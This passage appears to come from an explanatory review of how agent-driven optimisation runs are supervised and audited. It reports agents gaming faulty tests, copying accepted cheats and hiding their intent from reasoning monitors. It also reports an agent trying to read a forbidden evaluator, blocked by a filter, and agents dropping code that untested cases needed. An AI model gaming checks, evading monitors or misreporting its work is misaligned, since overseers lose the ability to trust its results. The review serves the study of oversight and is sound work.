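The fastest version passed the existing tests but returned some wrong neighbours. The program computes a distance by adding 12 squared differences, rounding as it goes. The fastest version added them in a different order, which slightly changed the rounding and moved some pairs across the boundary at *r*. Codex found and repaired the error when it audited the code. The repaired program uses the quick calculation only to discard pairs that are clearly too far apart, then recomputes the remaining distances in the original order.

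The repair kept about 92% of the time saved, so most of the gain was real. But both repaired versions were slower than the faulty one, so a supervisor that watched only the score would have counted both as failures. AVO would also have rejected them, since it saves a candidate only if it is at least as fast as the best so far. An audit must therefore be able to withdraw a saved best as well as reject new candidates.

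Ju also started a second Claude run from Codex's last version, and it reached 207.3 milliseconds before the account's usage limit ended it. When a point has more neighbours than the user asked for, the program has to keep the nearest ones. The agent removed the code that does this for requests of 256 neighbours or more, but the tests covered only requests of up to 64. The result was still exact on the particle data, because every point had fewer than the 1,000 neighbours requested, but other users with denser data could get wrong results. The step that removed this code saved less than 3 milliseconds, about 1% of the running time.

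### An average that hides the damage

A score can also rise while part of the result gets much worse. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* calls it an inversion when the overall score ranks two candidates in the wrong order. Its example is a model that predicts how much land burns around the world. The model predicted too many fires in several regions where little burns, so an agent could raise the overall score by lowering the model's predictions. That helps in those regions but can ruin the predictions for boreal forest, where fires are common.

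In one run, the agent produced two serious candidates.

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal forest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

Averaging makes such damage easy to miss. If boreal forest made up 5% of the average, a fall of 0.086 there would lower the overall score by only 0.0043, and an average gain of 0.0045 everywhere else would make up for it.

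The researchers moved the decision to a loop outside the agent. The loop waits until an evaluation has finished and its result files are complete, then sends a summary to a second language model, which acts as judge. The summary must cover where a candidate helps, where it harms, and what distinguishes those cases. Depending on the judge's answer, the loop does nothing, sends the agent a correction, or reopens a run the agent had ended. Here the judge rejected the higher-scoring candidate because of the boreal forest.

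The paper argues that the overall score favoured the worse candidate, but its own example is closer to a tie. The two scores differ by 0.0007, which is within noise, and a sensible noise margin would not have counted either candidate as an improvement on the baseline. The example clearly shows that a score can fail to reflect serious damage, but it is a single run, and the paper doesn't measure how often the loop improves the final choice. The ordinary instructions already required regional checks, yet one run without the loop still damaged the boreal predictions, so asking the agent to check its own work was not always enough.

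### Pressure, failure and cheating

A supervisor could plausibly lead to more gaming, because an agent that has run out of honest ideas and keeps being told to find an improvement may turn to exploiting faults in the evaluator. CORAL's instructions for a single agent tell it never to stop until it reaches or beats the best score. On Prism, EvoX reported a score of 30.5, but the real limit was probably 26.26. An agent told to beat EvoX's score could then have succeeded only by exploiting the fault in the evaluator.

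The closest experimental evidence is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments on programming problems. Each problem had one visible test with a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were told not to write code for particular test inputs, and to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

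Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The table shows how often they did so under other conditions, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

| Condition | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 6% | 44% |
| Six teammates in view whose honest code had failed | 0% | 14% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in view | 4% | 94% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance | 96% | 68% |
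| A chat warning from an honest agent, before any cheat was accepted | 64% | 21% |

The result for failing teammates is the most relevant to plateaus. Those agents saw only honest code, but they also saw that it did not pass. The record of a long plateau contains much the same information. The first comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the agents who read the sentence worked alone and the others worked in teams. Its result is still a concern for optimisation runs, where an agent knows that the evaluator's score decides what counts as progress.

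Vaid did not test a supervisor, however. No agent received a message to keep trying, and the experiments didn't vary how often an agent itself had failed. Ju gave an agent a target that might be impossible but did not do a run without the target, so the rounding error can't be attributed to pressure. These studies therefore don't test whether repeated failure or pressure from a supervisor increases cheating. Researchers could test this using the problems with a faulty test. After each honest failure, the software could tell some agents to try a new approach and give others only their score, and the researchers could then compare how many in each group eventually cheat.

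The experiments show how one exploit could affect the rest of a run. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. A fresh session may therefore remove this effect, but in an optimisation run the exploit would still be in the saved program.

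Models responded very differently when they could see an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases, whereas cheating by OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%. A result about pressure on one model might therefore not hold for another.

### Keeping the evaluator private

Instructions alone don't keep an agent away from the evaluator. During a circle-packing run, an EvoTrias agent tried to open the evaluator's source code although its instructions prohibited this, and a filter outside the agent blocked it. Ai and colleagues give this as an example and don't say how often it happened. EvoTrias also reads each score directly from the evaluator's result file, so an agent can't report a false one.

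Privacy can also make legitimate work harder. EvoTrias's filter blocks the small test programs that help an agent diagnose a problem. The single CORAL agent did 0.066 worse on new kinds of signal when it couldn't see the source, probably because the code helped it understand the task. A developer could publish the scoring formula and hide only the test cases, but the exposure experiment didn't include that version.

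A private evaluator can still have faults. An agent could find by trial and error that crashing on hard cases raises its average score. Before a long run, a developer should submit deliberately bad programs, such as one that crashes or returns an invalid answer, and check that they score badly.

### Testing on inputs the search never scored

Held-out tests check a program on inputs that the search did not use. The gain from AVO's attention kernels held up in such tests. During the seven-day run, the evaluator tested the kernels on only eight configurations, with a single batch size (the number of texts processed at once) for each text length. Chen and colleagues later tested them on 80 configurations, with text lengths from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens and batch sizes from 1 to 16.

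| Kernel | Compared with | Average gain | Faster on, of 80 | Faster on, of the 72 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | cuDNN | 10.0% | 68 | At least 60 |
| Standard attention | FlashAttention-4 | 3.0% | 74 | At least 66 |
| Grouped-query attention | cuDNN | 7.1% | 75 | At least 67 |
| Grouped-query attention | FlashAttention-4 | 2.5% | 68 | At least 60 |

The 80 configurations include the eight from the search. The last column counts all eight as AVO wins, which gives the lowest possible number of wins on the 72 unseen configurations. Even then, AVO's kernels were faster on at least 83% of them in every comparison.

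The average gain over cuDNN was larger than the 3.5% maximum in the original tests, perhaps because NVIDIA's engineers had tuned cuDNN most carefully for common sizes. The average alone doesn't show that the standard kernel was no faster than cuDNN on 12 of the 80 configurations. The test covered different input sizes on only one type of chip, so it doesn't show that the gains would carry over to other hardware.

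Held-out tests take extra computation, and they work only if the search doesn't use their results. If a supervisor uses held-out scores to choose its next direction, the search can start to fit those cases too. A developer could reserve one set for checks during the run and another for a single test at the end. EvoTrias's gain on the OR-Tools solver still needs such a final test before anyone relies on it.

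The same problem arises when a full evaluation is too slow to run on every candidate. In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues explain that agents then rely on shorter training or less data, which can favour candidates that look good early and fail later. Their system evaluates every candidate under the same conditions, starting with quick tests and making them more thorough as the search converges. It set a record on one machine-learning task within 12 hours, but this was a single run.

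When a supervisor detects a plateau, it could use the same idea and evaluate the leading candidates more thoroughly before it sends any advice. The software would have to score the old best candidate again under the new conditions. Otherwise, a lucky result from a quick test could make every later candidate look like a failure.

### Audits that can withdraw a result

An audit can look for errors that no existing test covers. Ju's audit found the rounding error, and a check after the second run found the missing code for dense inputs. Adding that code slowed the final program by only 7.5 milliseconds. In both cases, the agent had changed the program in a way that the people and agents who wrote the tests had not expected. Audits are therefore useful after a large gain or a change of method, with new tests for whatever the change assumes.

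A second model can also catch cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. This is a problem for systems that save failed attempts so that agents don't repeat them. A developer could remove the rejected code and keep only a note of why it was rejected, though Vaid leaves the effect of removing it to future research.

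Some supervisors could also read an agent's written reasoning for signs of gaming. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which such a monitor detected gaming in coding tasks. When the researchers included the monitor's findings in the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept gaming the tests but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. This change came from training, not from messages during a run. A company that also trains its models on these runs should keep the monitor's findings out of the reward, or it may lose the warning signs.

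### Permission to report that no progress is possible

An agent has less reason to invent a new best result if it is allowed to end a run without one. Codex's goal document for the nearest-neighbour search let the agent stop when further changes had no credible benefit. A later order to continue until the search took less than 200 milliseconds removed that option.

Permission to abort does not by itself prevent cheating. Every agent in Vaid's experiments could write ABORT, yet nearly all gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Because all the agents had this option, the experiments don't measure how much it reduced cheating.

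Agents may also use the permission too early. In the fire-model study, they tended to stop after a single pass, once they had found one defensible idea. In two runs, the external loop in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* sent the agent back to work before accepting an answer. A supervisor could do the same by asking what the agent has tried and why each attempt failed, requesting any obvious missing test, and then accepting a report of no progress as a valid result. Organon's agent met a similar standard before it ended its Prism run early.
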